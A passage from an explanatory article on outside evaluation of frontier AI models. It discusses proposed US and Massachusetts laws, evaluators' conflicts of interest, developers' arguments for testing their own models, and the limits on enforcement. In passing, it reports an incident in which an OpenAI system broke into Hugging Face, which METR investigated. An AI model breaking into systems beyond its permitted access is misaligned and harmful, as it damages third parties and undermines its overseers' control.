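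A law could reduce the uncertainty by stating what employees may tell an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to staff as well as documents. The Massachusetts amendment would entitle evaluators to reasonable answers to relevant questions and would stop developers from using contracts to block protected disclosures by safety staff. But evaluators probably learn most of what matters from ordinary technical conversations, which might not count as protected disclosures.

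### A small circle of experts

People who can test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident in which an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives nevertheless think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through careful reasoning and has long worried about AI.

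The same closeness appears among people who advise on regulation. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published its report on California's law, one author had gone to Anthropic and an adviser had gone to OpenAI. Another author had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. These moves don't show that the report favoured anyone, and the move to the state office is how a state acquires expertise. But an official who excluded everyone who had worked or would later work in the industry would have few people left to consult.

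Gujarat's reform changed how auditors were paid, which would not have removed personal ties such as marriage. Evaluators can disclose these ties and step aside in the worst cases. In other cases, a second team with different connections can repeat the critical parts of the evaluation. Such repetition is also the better response to suspicions about METR, because a link between two people is a reason to check a finding but doesn't show that it is wrong.

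Governments could also use evaluators more removed from the developers. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit important matters, such as how often a model creates weaknesses in software. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals have the expertise and would be glad to find faults, but each might exaggerate the other's, or both might be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. They would also see secrets that companies and governments want to keep.

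### The case for leaving testing to the developers

OpenAI argues that frequent outside reviews would slow the release of models that defend computers against attack, and so increase the risks that legislators fear. The argument has some force. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, delaying its release to defenders gives attackers more time to find them first. A developer can start testing its own model at once, while an outsider has to negotiate access, vet its staff and learn unfamiliar tools.

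Security is another reason to let developers test their own models, since every outsider who handles an unreleased model could leak it. Few people can do this work well, so a law that requires them to write reports may take them away from making models safer. Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), raised "significant practical and implementation concerns" about an audit requirement proposed in the Massachusetts House. A rushed evaluation could also do harm if people trusted it too much.

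These objections apply most strongly to a rule requiring an outsider's approval before a model is released, which neither bill contains. In Massachusetts, the evaluators would work on a schedule, and a developer could release a model the day before they arrived. Evaluations might still slow the company down by taking up engineers' time, but that burden is modest for a company that spends billions of dollars a year. Lawmakers could reduce it further by accepting one good evaluation in several states, which would also address OpenAI's complaint about confusion.

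A dozen vetted outsiders working on a developer's own computers would add little to the security risk its employees already pose. Developers also give outsiders access when it suits them, as OpenAI did with METR.

Talent is scarce partly because of who pays for it. If only developers offer good salaries, most qualified people will work for them. Steady demand for evaluations would give others a reason to learn the work. Evaluating five developers every 120 days would require at least 15 evaluations a year. The Massachusetts amendment lets a company divide the work among specialists, so no single team has to understand both viruses and computer networks. Building up enough good evaluators would probably take several years. Meanwhile, a legislature might sensibly start with fewer, more thorough evaluations and assign the most dangerous questions to the best evaluators.

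Developers would still do most of the testing, since they have the computers and can test a model every day while it is in training. Their speed is an advantage in that work, but much less of one in choosing what the tests must show, repeating a sample of them, and reporting the results to someone who can act on them.

The bills are weakest on that last point. Massachusetts could publish an alarming report but could not use it to stop anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could recommend changes, and regulations would set out when a developer has to make them. The power to suspend a model would apply only to a risk that is already present or impending. If a verifier concluded that nobody can tell whether a model is safe, that finding would probably not justify an emergency order, and the developer could keep using the model unless the regulations provided otherwise.
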